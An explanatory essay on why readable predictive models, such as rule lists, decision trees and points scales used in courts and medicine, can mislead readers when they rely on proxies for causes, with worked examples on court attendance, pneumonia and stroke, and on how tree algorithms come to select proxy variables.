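# Why an interpretable model can still mislead when it uses proxies for causes

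## What a readable model tells its reader, and what it does not

An interpretable model is a predictive model simple enough for a person to follow from the facts of a case to the prediction. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, lenders use them to score borrowers, and physicians have written hundreds of them to estimate patients' risks. A black box, by contrast, is a model that outsiders cannot follow, because the calculation is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. With an interpretable model, a judge can check the steps and a defendant can dispute the facts entered into it. But the variables that predict an outcome need not cause it, so someone who mistakes the model's rules for the reasons behind the outcome can be misled, even when the model is accurate and nothing in it is hidden.

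### Rule lists, trees and points scales

A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction. Suppose a court used this invented one to predict whether a defendant will miss the next court date:

1. If the defendant lives in the North district and has missed at least one earlier court date, predict a missed date.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant has missed three or more earlier court dates, predict a missed date.
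3. Otherwise, predict that the defendant will appear.

A decision tree reaches its prediction by a sequence of questions about the case, each answer leading to the next question or to a result. Each question is a "split", because it divides the cases into two groups. The same rules, drawn as a tree, come out like this:

- Does the defendant live in the North district?
  - Yes. Has the defendant missed at least one earlier date?
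    - Yes: predict a missed date.
    - No: predict an appearance.
  - No. Has the defendant missed three or more earlier dates?
    - Yes: predict a missed date.
    - No: predict an appearance.

Suppose a defendant called Daniel lives in the North district and has missed one earlier court date. In the list, the first rule fits him, so the later rules are not used. In the tree, he gets two yes answers, and the prediction is a missed date. The two agree because any path from the top of a tree to a result can be read as an if-then rule, as Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*. If Daniel had lived in another district and had the same single absence, the model would have predicted that he would appear.

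*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a short rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes in more than 130 factors and is widely used in the US justice system.

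A points scale adds up the points for every line that fits the case, and a table converts the total into a risk. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a scale that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which the table converts to a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, or 26.9%. The scale shows the reader, as a tree would, which facts entered the prediction and how each one affected it.

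This has limits even before we ask how the model relates to the world. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines "simulatability" as a person's ability to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It depends on size, because a very deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A small tree can also mislead its reader. Suppose another defendant lives in the North district and has missed four court dates. Her path through the tree begins with the district, but she would have received the same prediction anywhere, because four absences are enough under the second rule. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports proofs that the number of surplus conditions on a path, those the prediction doesn't need, can grow arbitrarily large as the number of variables grows. The path is still correct as an explanation,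 but "because she lives in the North district" would misreport what decided her case, even though the same reason would be accurate for Daniel.

### How, why, and whether it is a good reason

People who ask for the reason behind the prediction about Daniel may want to know how the model arrived at it, which the tree shows in full. They may instead want to know why defendants like Daniel miss court dates, which depends on people's lives and on how courts work. Or they may want to know whether a court may properly hold it against someone that they live in the North district.

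In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too many and too complex for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive when the rules are clear but nobody can say why the relationship in them should hold. Simplifying a model fixes inscrutability but can leave the model just as nonintuitive. Being able to simulate a model, they write, has "nothing to say about why the model behaves the way it does". Explaining that, they argue, requires an account of how its developers built it, and judging whether its rules are a defensible basis for decisions is a further task.

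Selbst and Barocas doubt that a model made only of true causes would settle everything, since causal relationships in human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. A cause may also be a bad reason for a decision. A chronic illness may well make a defendant miss hearings, but a court might still refuse to jail anyone for being ill.

A *faithful explanation* is a correct account of how the model computed its prediction. A *justified explanation* also either identifies what causes the outcome (causal justification) or gives a legitimate reason for the decision (normative justification). A readable model has a faithful explanation built in, but whether that explanation is also justified, in either sense, depends on facts and standards that are not in the model.

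### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Rudin is probably the best-known advocate of readable models, and she draws this line herself. In machine learning, Rudin writes, "explanation" refers to an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works, and she calls the terminology misleading. Her target at that point is the practice of fitting a second, simpler model to a black box and calling the result an explanation. But the distinction applies just as well to the models she recommends. Her claim for them is that their explanations are faithful to what the model computes, and this is a claim about the model only. (She does list causality among the constraints that a designer may choose to impose on an interpretable model. A designer who wants it has to put it there.)

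Some definitions of "interpretable" are stricter than others. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeats the contrast between how a model works and how the world works, but its glossary defines a model as interpretable only if its variables and mechanisms also fit the essential scientific knowledge of the field. By that standard, the court's short tree might not qualify if nobody who studies court attendance could explain why it uses the district. In most of the literature, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its steps, and this weaker definition leaves room for the reader's mistake.

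Statisticians had terms for this problem before machine learning took it up. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes three purposes for building models. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of a dataset compactly. Predictive modelling aims at accurate predictions for new cases. Explanatory modelling starts from a theory of what causes what and uses data to test it. The same equation could serve any of these purposes, but the modeller's assumptions and the conclusions anyone may draw would differ.

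Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, apply this framework to medical prediction. They simulated a population in which they set the causes of kidney disease themselves. Diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin, while insulin had no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription but leaving out diabetes, and tested it on another 100,000. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the model ranked the sick patient higher about 80% of the time. Insulin prescription was the strongest of the four predictors, which is correct as a description of the data. But a patient who took it for a causal explanation and stopped taking insulin would not protect his kidneys and would probably damage his health.

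That model was a black box, and the researchers used an after-the-fact method to see what it relied on. They say explicitly that their conclusion also covers models that are transparent by design, such as simple trees and sum scores. Any model that learns associations from data can show its reader only those associations, however easy they are to see. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) likewise argues that training minimises predictive error, so no degree of transparency implies causal understanding. Knowing that one variable in a model is causal does not help much with the others. Carriero and colleagues observe that the assumptions needed to estimate a causal effect typically hold for at most one variable in a model, so a causal reading of the rest needs some other justification.

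### Causes, interventions and proxies

The most useful notion of cause here is based on what would happen if somebody changed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says roughly that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way changes E. The right way is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside, independently of whatever normally determines it. Philosophers object that this definition is circular, because setting a variable is already causing something. The encyclopedia accepts that the definition cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but argues that it is still informative. The definition is useful to someone reading a model because it specifies the test a causal claim would have to pass.

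In the stock example, a diagram has one arrow from "air pressure" to "barometer reading" and another from "air pressure" to "storm", with no arrow between the reading and the storm. A falling barometer predicts storms very well because low pressure produces both. If someone instead sets the needle by hand to random positions, the reading no longer tracks the pressure or predicts storms, and moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

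The court's tree could rest on a diagram of the same shape, with "insecure shift work" at the top. One arrow runs from it to "lives in the North district", because rents are low there, and another to "misses court dates", because people who cannot swap a shift cannot always get to a hearing. If M is missing a date and D is the district, then P(M | D = North) is the share of North residents who miss their dates. P(M | do(D = North)), where "do" marks an intervention, is the share of people who would miss them if a lottery had assigned them to North. Under this diagram, the first quantity differs between districts and the second does not. Moving Daniel across town would change the tree's prediction for him but not his shifts.

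Suppose instead that no bus runs from the North district to the courthouse. Then the diagram would have an arrow from the district to the missed dates, and moving Daniel out of the district would improve his chances of turning up. The court's records and the tree could be the same in both cases, so the tree's splits don't show which diagram is correct.

A *proxy* is a variable that predicts an outcome because it is associated with a cause of the outcome, or with how the outcome is recorded, and not because changing it would change the outcome. The district is a proxy in the shift-work story and a cause in the bus story. The clause about recording covers a further possibility: if clerks in the North district log every late arrival as an absence, living there predicts recorded absences even among people who behave no differently from anyone else. (Epidemiologists have a neighbouring usage.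 *Epidemiological Methods* calls one risk factor "proxy to" another when the two are correlated and only one of them matters, which is a statement about statistical contribution and not about interventions.)

Lawyers and fairness researchers usually mean something else by "proxy". For them it is a variable that stands in for membership of a legally protected group, such as a race or a sex. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives a person's name and the languages spoken at home as examples. It defines a predictor as free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would leave the predictions unchanged. This intervention tests for an effect on the *prediction*, whereas the barometer test looks for an effect on the *outcome*. Prince and Schwarcz, whose work *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses, give a narrower legal definition, in which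 the variable must predict the outcome because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and that outcome. A variable that merely happens to correlate with race does not qualify. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys these and other definitions and concludes that no single clear one exists, only a cluster of related concerns.

A single variable can be a proxy for both a cause and a protected group. If insecure work makes people miss court dates and is common in the North district, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, then the district is a proxy for both. Location indicators, which record where a person lives or is handled, are especially prone to this. One real location indicator is the county factor in Pennsylvania's sentencing tool. The two problems still need separate evidence, because showing that the district tracks ethnicity does not explain why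 people miss court. Finding the cause also leaves open whether the court may use the district.

### Where the error lies

When a readable model misleads through a proxy, the explanation describes the model accurately, but the reader infers something false from it. For example, it is true that the model predicted a missed date because Daniel lives in the North district and has missed one before. A reader can easily take this to mean that Daniel is likely to miss his date because he lives in the North district, but that is a causal claim, and it is false in the shift-work story.

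An explanation of a black box can be wrong about the model itself, before anyone draws conclusions about causes. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce the predictions of a tool that never uses it. If she is right, ProPublica's claim about COMPAS was wrong. Replacing the black box with a decision tree prevents this error, because the reader can see the computation itself and needs no approximation of it. But seeing the computation does not justify conclusions about what causes crime.

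A readable model does put the suspicious variable in plain view, and Rudin is right to count this in its favour. She cites a neural network that had been reading the word "portable" on x-ray images, a word that describes the equipment rather than the patient's condition, and argues that nobody could have missed this with an interpretable model. The benefit depends on what the reader does next. Lipton warns that learned associations may come from unobserved causes of both variables, but still sees a use for them as hypotheses that scientists could test. A court that treated the district split as a hypothesis would ask about people's shifts, the buses, and how the clerks log late arrivals.

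## How a variable that is not the cause can predict the outcome

A court that wanted to know why the North district appears in its tree would have several stories to check. A variable can predict an outcome without directly producing it in at least five ways, and what would happen if somebody changed the variable is different in each. (Chance can also produce a correlation, but one that arose by chance tends to disappear in new cases, so it is a smaller worry in a model that keeps predicting well.)

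### A shared background cause

In the shift-work example, insecure work affects both where defendants live and whether they miss court dates, so their district can predict missed dates. Suppose a court has records on 1,000 defendants. Wherever they live, half of those with insecure shift work and 10% of the others miss a date. But most of the shift workers live in the North.

| | Live in the North | Live elsewhere |
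|---|---|---|
| Insecure shift work | 150 of 300 miss a date (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No insecure shift work | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Everyone | 160 of 400 (40%) | 100 of 600 (17%) |

A court with no record of people's work would see only the bottom row, where North residents miss dates more than twice as often as other people. If a lottery reassigned everyone's home, both rates in that row would move to about 26%, and the total number of missed dates would stay at 260.

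The same thing happens in a simulation by Microsoft researchers, who knew the true causes because they had programmed them. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained a model to predict which of them would renew a subscription. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they encountered more bugs. They were also more likely to report bugs and to renew. The model therefore predicted that customers who reported many bugs would renew, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one slightly discouraged it.

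Product need was missing from that model's data, but a proxy can look important even when the data include the shared cause. In the same simulation, the company spent more on advertising to heavy users and to people with a recent upgrade, and both heavy use and a recent upgrade made renewal more likely. Advertising spending had no effect on renewal, but it was still one of the model's three strongest predictors, because a learning algorithm may rely more on one variable that summarises several causes than on the causes themselves.

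### A place that shapes the real causes

In the bus story, the district is an indirect cause because it acts through the long journey to court. Moving across town would help Daniel turn up, but so would a minibus provided by the court if he stayed where he was.

"Changing the district" is ambiguous. If the city redrew its boundaries so that Daniel's street fell into the next district, the tree's prediction for him would change even though his journey stayed the same. So a causal claim about a location indicator has to specify whether the change is a new home, a new bus line or a new district label.

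### A sign of an earlier condition

Some variables predict an outcome because they are traces of an illness or event that is still having effects. Suppose diseased blood vessels cause a first stroke, which leaves a patient paralysed on one side, and the same disease later causes a second stroke. The disease is again a shared cause, but here the paralysis is easier to mistake for a cause of the second stroke because it comes first and belongs to the same medical history. Restoring the patient's movement would not treat the diseased blood vessels that cause the second stroke.

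A published rule list for stroke begins with exactly this variable. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, wanted an alternative to CHADS2, a points scale that doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They worked from insurance claims on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. They found 12,586 patients with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records on either side of it, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the year after the diagnosis. The possible ingredients for the rules were 4,146 drugs and conditions from the patients' earlier records, along with age and sex. The method, Bayesian Rule Lists, searches for short lists that fit the data. The researchers ran it five times on overlapping parts of the data, and one run gave this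 list:

| First rule that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year (95% interval) | What the condition is |
|---|---|---|
| Hemiplegia, and over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8) | Paralysis of one side of the body, often after a severe stroke |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7) | A mark of an earlier stroke |
| Transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% (19.5–28.4) | A "mini-stroke" |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6) | Disease in an artery that supplies the brain |
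| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2) | A symptom with many possible causes |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4) | |
| Everyone else | 8.7% (7.9–9.6) | |

The conditions at the top of the list are mostly signs of earlier disease. Letham and colleagues also write that the first half of the list covers a history of stroke in order of severity. The best candidate for a cause is the narrowed carotid artery, since a clot that forms there can travel to the brain. Yet the risk given by the artery rule is about a quarter of that given by the paralysis rule. This is partly because the artery rule applies only to patients who match none of the first three rules. But a sign of severe disease can also predict stroke better than one of the disease's mechanisms does, so a reader who took the highest risk for the strongest cause would mistake a sign of disease for its cause.

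The list can still be useful for predicting strokes. Given one patient who went on to have a stroke and one who did not, lists learned in this way ranked the two correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for CHADS2. But the data are insurance claims, so if a clinic billed for the aftercare of an old stroke under the code for a stroke, the old stroke could look like a new one. Paralysis would then predict how clinics bill as well as who has a new stroke.

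### A treatment given because of the variable

In the best-known medical case, a rule predicted lower risk for patients who were actually in more danger. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh was trying to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes applying a rule-learning program to data on 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died in hospital. The program learned its rules from 9,847 of the patients, and the other 4,352 were used to test them. A typical rule predicted high risk if the patient's systolic blood pressure was below 60.

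On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. This rule is reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. The two main 1990s papers on the rule learner don't print it. According to the 2015 paper, the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

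Caruana and colleagues then fitted a new model to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and the same pattern appeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients too get earlier and more aggressive care, but they present this as something to investigate.

The diagram has two paths from asthma to death, a direct one that raises the risk and one through intensive care that lowers it. In these hospitals the second effect was larger, so P(death | asthma) was lower than P(death | no asthma) among inpatients. The project needed to know P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), but could not estimate this from its records because every patient in them had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that any model from these data had really learned to predict the risk of death for inpatients.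 In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have removed the problem, but they judged such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have been treated at home.

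A later dataset partly addressed this problem. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used data on 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. They counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock as a bad outcome in itself, so patients who survived one of these because of intensive care no longer looked low-risk.

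Asthma is a proxy for intensive care, which is not among the 46 variables in the data, but unlike the barometer it may also affect the outcome. If someone developed asthma while doctors went on treating asthmatics as they did, that person's risk of dying from pneumonia in hospital might fall. Asthma would then be a cause of survival, but only through the doctors' treatment, and only until somebody used the rule to send asthmatics home. Because the data do not include intensive care, nobody can confirm the intensive-care explanation from them alone, and it rests on what the researchers knew about hospital practice. It is still plausible, and it would be hard to find another reason why asthma should protect people from pneumonia.

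Sometimes a model includes a treatment but not the condition that led to it. The insulin prescriptions in Carriero and colleagues' simulation and the discounts in the subscription data are both examples. Sales staff tended to offer large discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave, so a large discount predicted that a customer would leave, even though the discounts made customers slightly more likely to stay.

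### A variable that affects the record

Courts have records of arrests but rarely observe crime directly. Arrests depend on both what people do and how many police patrol their neighbourhood. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year, and that police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the second. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model trained on these records would treat residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate. Moving to the second neighbourhood would halve a resident's chance of arrest without changing their chance of offending.

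Whether the neighbourhood is a cause therefore depends on the outcome in question. It is a cause of arrests and a proxy for nothing if arrests are all the court cares about. If the court takes the score as a prediction of crime, the neighbourhood misleads it. (The county factor in Pennsylvania's sentencing tool raises the same question.)

Recorded outcomes in medical data can also be proxies. In the pneumonia records, Cooper and colleagues counted a patient as alive once the hospital had discharged or transferred them. If hospitals sent some dying patients back to nursing homes, those patients would appear in the data as survivors, so living in a nursing home would predict survival even if it did not make patients more likely to survive.

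The way data is recorded can also turn a predictor into a proxy. The pneumonia database recorded a zero when a test result was normal and also when there was no result. Caruana and colleagues found that their model predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. They suggest that doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The zero helps predict risk because it reflects the doctor's impression of the patient, but skipping the test would not make anyone healthier.

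### A test for proxies

Psychiatric researchers have faced these problems for decades, because mental disorders have many known predictors and few known causes. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) proposed criteria for separating causal risk factors from markers. A follow-up by Kraemer, Stice and colleagues, *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (2001), defines the terms. A *correlate* is anything associated with the outcome. A *risk factor* is a correlate that comes before the outcome. A *causal risk factor* is one that has been shown to change the outcome when somebody changes it. Among the other risk factors, a *fixed marker* is one that nobody can change, such as year of birth, and a *variable marker* is one that can change without affecting the risk. In the shift-work story, the district is a variable marker.

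The 2001 paper then describes how two risk factors, A and B, can work together. This depends on which came first, whether they are correlated, and which one "dominates". To test for dominance, a researcher predicts the outcome in four ways: from A alone, from B alone, from "A and B", and from "A or B". A dominates if A alone predicts the outcome best, and the two factors codominate if one of the combinations does.

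| Relationship | Which comes first | Correlated? | Which dominates | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a proxy for A | A, or neither | Yes | A | Social class, if poor access to health care and schooling were the real cause |
| A and B overlap | Neither | Yes | Both | Two depression scales that predict suicide attempts |
| A and B are independent | Neither | No | Both | Sex and ethnicity as predictors of obesity |
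| B mediates A | A | Yes | B, or both | HIV infection, between injecting drugs and AIDS |
| A moderates B | A | No | Both | Sex, which alters how strongly early puberty predicts panic disorder |

To apply this test to the invented court data, let A be insecure shift work and B be living in the North. One of the paper's measures is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between prediction and outcome corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Predicting a missed date for every shift worker gives a kappa of 0.42, and predicting one for every North resident gives 0.25. Predicting one only for people who are both gives 0.36, and predicting one for anyone who is either gives 0.32. Shift work alone has the highest kappa, so it dominates. If people had their insecure jobs before they moved to the North, or if neither came first, living in the North is a proxy for shift work.

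This test is useful partly because it needs no experiment. Kraemer and colleagues avoided definitions that assume the causes are already known, and they treat the results as hypotheses for a trial to check. But the test does require a record of A. A court that never asked about work could not run it, and neither could the pneumonia researchers without a variable for intensive care.

The test also gives different results for the other routes. In the bus story, the district comes before the journey and the journey dominates, so the test labels the journey a mediator of the district. The same would hold for asthma and intensive care, if the data included both. In the stroke list, an earlier stroke comes before the paralysis it causes. If the earlier stroke dominated, the test would correctly label the paralysis its proxy. But paralysis is also a sign that the stroke was severe, so the two together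 may well predict better than either alone. The test would then label paralysis a partial mediator, as if it were a step on the way to the next stroke. Kraemer and colleagues warn that some mediators will turn out not to be links in any causal chain.

The test fails for police records because it assumes that errors in measuring A, B and the outcome are independent of one another. That assumption is false when the neighbourhood influences whether an offence is recorded, and the neighbourhood can then pass every step and be wrongly identified as a risk factor for crime. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

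### When location has a real but indirect effect

The test separates a proxy from a distant cause by which variable came first, and for location this is often unclear. If people lose secure jobs and then move to the North for its low rents, their work came first and the district is a proxy for it. If people instead grow up in the North and can find only insecure work nearby, the district came first and the work mediates its effect. The table of 1,000 defendants could be identical in both cases. For variables that change over a lifetime, Kraemer and colleagues suggest picking a threshold and recording when each person first crossed it. A court would need to know when each defendant moved to the North and when they first took an insecure job, and few case files are likely to contain either date.

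Both stories may also be partly true. Moving people into the North would then make them miss more dates, but the effect would be smaller than the gap between 40% and 17% in the records. In the notation used earlier, P(M | do(D = North)) would be higher than the same quantity for other districts, but by less than the difference in P(M | D). Treating the district as a pure proxy would miss a real effect, which a reader would overestimate by taking the whole gap between the tree's figures as causal.

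A mathematical result shows why we cannot tell from the model alone whether an input is a cause. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, changing one input while holding the others fixed has an average effect on the prediction only if that input is a direct cause of the outcome. The data must include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects, they must reflect the causal diagram faithfully, and the model must match the probabilities in the data exactly. In the bus story, if the data included journey times and there were no other path from the district to the missed dates, the district would have no effect on the prediction under these conditions.

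If a direct cause is missing from the data, however, other variables can take its place. Cheng and colleagues regard two kinds as suitable substitutes, "activators", which influence the missing cause, and "proxies", which are effects of it. The district is an activator when journey times are missing and a proxy when shift work is missing. Treating them alike seems fair if the aim is to see what the model has picked up on, but it hides the difference that matters to Daniel, which is that only changing an activator changes the outcome.

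More detailed data can help, because a district combines several things. Kraemer and colleagues describe how researchers broke down social class, which predicts later psychiatric problems in children, into parts such as low parental education, harsh child-rearing, single parenthood and frequent changes of childcare. The researchers found that each part predicted the problems too. A court could likewise replace "North district" with journey time, type of work and the habits of the local clerks. Caruana and colleagues warn that the apparent effect of a variable in their models can change when other variables are added, because the models rest on correlation. If the district's apparent effect disappeared once the court added journey times, the bus would be the first thing to look into.

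## How learning algorithms come to choose the proxy

A decision tree can split on a defendant's district even when the court has recorded the real cause of missed dates. The algorithm that builds the tree compares columns by how well each one separates defendants who missed court from those who appeared, regardless of whether the column is a cause. If the district tracks the cause closely and the court has recorded the cause badly, the algorithm can choose the district.

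### How a tree chooses its splits

Much tree-building software follows CART (classification and regression trees, 1984). CART usually scores a group of cases by its *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with the outcome. The impurity is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. It is 0 when all the cases have the same outcome and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when half of them have the outcome.

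The *Gini gain* of a split is the impurity before it minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two new groups. In *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, Strobl (2005) describes how the algorithm first finds the best cut for each variable, then splits on the variable whose best cut has the highest Gini gain. It repeats both steps within each new group until it meets a stopping rule. Computer scientists call this "greedy" because the algorithm takes the best split available now without checking whether another would lead to a better tree later.

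### When the court records the cause badly

A second invented court serves two equally large districts, East and West. Half of its defendants have unstable housing, and 60% of them miss court, compared with 20% of the rest. Housing is unstable for 80% of defendants in East and 20% in West. Among defendants with the same housing status, those from East and West miss court equally often. The housing field in the court's files is correct for only 70% of defendants, and the errors are unrelated to district or to who misses court.

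Overall, 40% of defendants miss court, so the impurity before any split is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Splitting on true housing would produce groups with impurities of 0.48 and 0.32, which average 0.40, a gain of 0.08. In East, 80% × 60% + 20% × 20% = 52% of defendants miss court, and the same calculation for West gives 28%. Of the defendants the field lists as having unstable housing, 70% actually have it, so 70% × 60% + 30% × 20% = 48% miss court, compared with 32% of the others.

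| Split on | Share who miss court in each group | Average impurity after the split | Gini gain | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True housing | 60% and 20% | 0.4000 | 0.0800 | 70% |
| District | 52% and 28% | 0.4512 | 0.0288 | 62% |
| Housing field | 48% and 32% | 0.4672 | 0.0128 | 60% |

The court has only the recorded housing field, not each person's actual housing status, so a tree with one split uses the district. With a cut-off of 50%, this tree predicts that everyone in East will miss court and everyone in West will appear, and it is right 62% of the time. A tree that split on the housing field would predict that everyone will appear, because fewer than half of the people in each group miss court, and it would be right 60% of the time.

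When a split divides the cases into equal halves, its gain is half the square of the gap between their rates of missing court. The district's gap is 24 percentage points, so its gain is 0.24² / 2 = 0.0288. If a variable agrees with true housing in a share *a* of cases, people in one half miss court at a rate of 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a) and people in the other at 0.2a + 0.6(1 − a). The gap is then 0.4(2a − 1), and the gain is 0.08(2a − 1)². As long as two variables each agree with the cause, true housing, more than half the time, the one that agrees more often has the larger gain. The district agrees 80% of the time and the field 70%, so the field would overtake the district only if it agreed more than 80% of the time.

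This derivation assumes that each variable divides the defendants in half and that its disagreements with the cause carry no further information about the outcome. Real records can violate the second assumption. If clerks tend to write "unstable" for people who have already missed the date in question, the housing field will predict missed dates better than its accuracy would suggest. Collecting more records of the same quality would not raise the field's gain, because the figures in the table are exact proportions and the gains would settle on them even with a million defendants.

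A larger tree would use both variables. After splitting on the district, it could split East on the housing field. Of the East residents listed as unstable, 56% miss court, against 45% of the other East residents. A tree that predicts a missed date only for the first group is right 63.8% of the time. The district is still at the top of this tree, even though giving people stable homes would change their attendance and renaming their district would not. If the field recorded housing without error, the tree would split on housing first, and the district would then have a gain of zero in both resulting groups.

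### When the cause is missing

An unrecorded cause is the extreme case of a badly recorded one. If the housing field were right only half the time, it would be no better than a coin toss, and the formula would give it a gain of zero. Deleting it would change nothing, and the algorithm would have no alternative to the district. The pneumonia researchers were in this position because their records included asthma but not intensive care.

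Some methods deliberately restrict which variables the algorithm can use at each step, and this can exclude a cause. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, and *ShadowVIMP*, a paper on a method for selecting variables, describes how each split in each tree can use only a random subset of the variables. Whenever that subset includes the district but leaves out housing, the district can stand in for housing, even if the court's housing records are perfect. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that the tree-building process also favours predictors that are correlated with other predictors. A forest is a black box, but analysts often use one to rank variables. If they then build a short, readable model from the top-ranked variables, that model may include the district as a result.

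### When the tree has to be small

People who want a readable model usually limit its size. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas et al., 2019) formulates the general problem as finding the most accurate model whose complexity stays below a chosen limit. For a decision tree, complexity can be the number of splits. When only a few splits are allowed, a variable that summarises several causes has an advantage over each of them.

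*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives an example of this in which three causes matter equally. In a version adapted to the court, a defendant misses the date whenever at least two of three problems apply: unstable housing, insecure work and no transport. Each problem affects 90% of people in East and 10% of people in West, independently of the other two, and the district has no effect of its own. A tree limited to one split is right 91% of the time if it splits on any one of the problems, and 97.2% of the time if it splits on the district. The best one-split tree therefore uses the proxy, even though all three causes are in the data without errors.

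A tree with five splits could get every case right by checking each problem in turn, without using the district. The greedy procedure would not find this tree, because it would split on the district first, where the gain is largest. It would then need five more splits in each half to get every case right, or 11 in total. So if the court limited the tree to five splits, the greedy tree would contain the proxy and make mistakes that the first tree avoids.

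The example works only if the districts differ sharply. If each problem affected 60% of people in East and 40% in West, asking about one problem would give the right prediction 76% of the time, and asking about the district only 64.8%. As long as the two percentages add up to 100, asking about the district gives better predictions only when each problem affects more than about 71% of people in East and fewer than about 29% in West. Kleinberg and Mullainathan present their construction as proof that this can happen and leave open how common the conditions are.

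### When a location has many categories

CART splits a location field by sorting its values into two groups. East and West can be separated in only one way, but a real location field may have dozens of values. With k values there are 2^(k−1) − 1 possible splits, which is 7 for four districts, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. The algorithm uses the best of them. Strobl compares this to running many statistical tests on the same data, where each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

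The effect can be large in a small dataset. Suppose a court has 200 defendants, ten from each of 20 districts, and 40% of them miss court for reasons unrelated to their district. Some districts will still have high rates by chance, and others low ones. Splitting the high-rate districts from the low-rate ones typically gives a gain of about 0.03. That is more than the 0.0128 gain from the housing field, which does contain information about a cause. With 20,000 defendants, the gain from chance would shrink to about 0.0003, so more data does solve this problem.

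*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) measured the bias in simulations with 120 cases. Each simulation had a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one set of 1,000 runs, none of the predictors was related to the outcome, so a fair procedure would have chosen each equally often, but CART trees chose the variables with more categories far more often.

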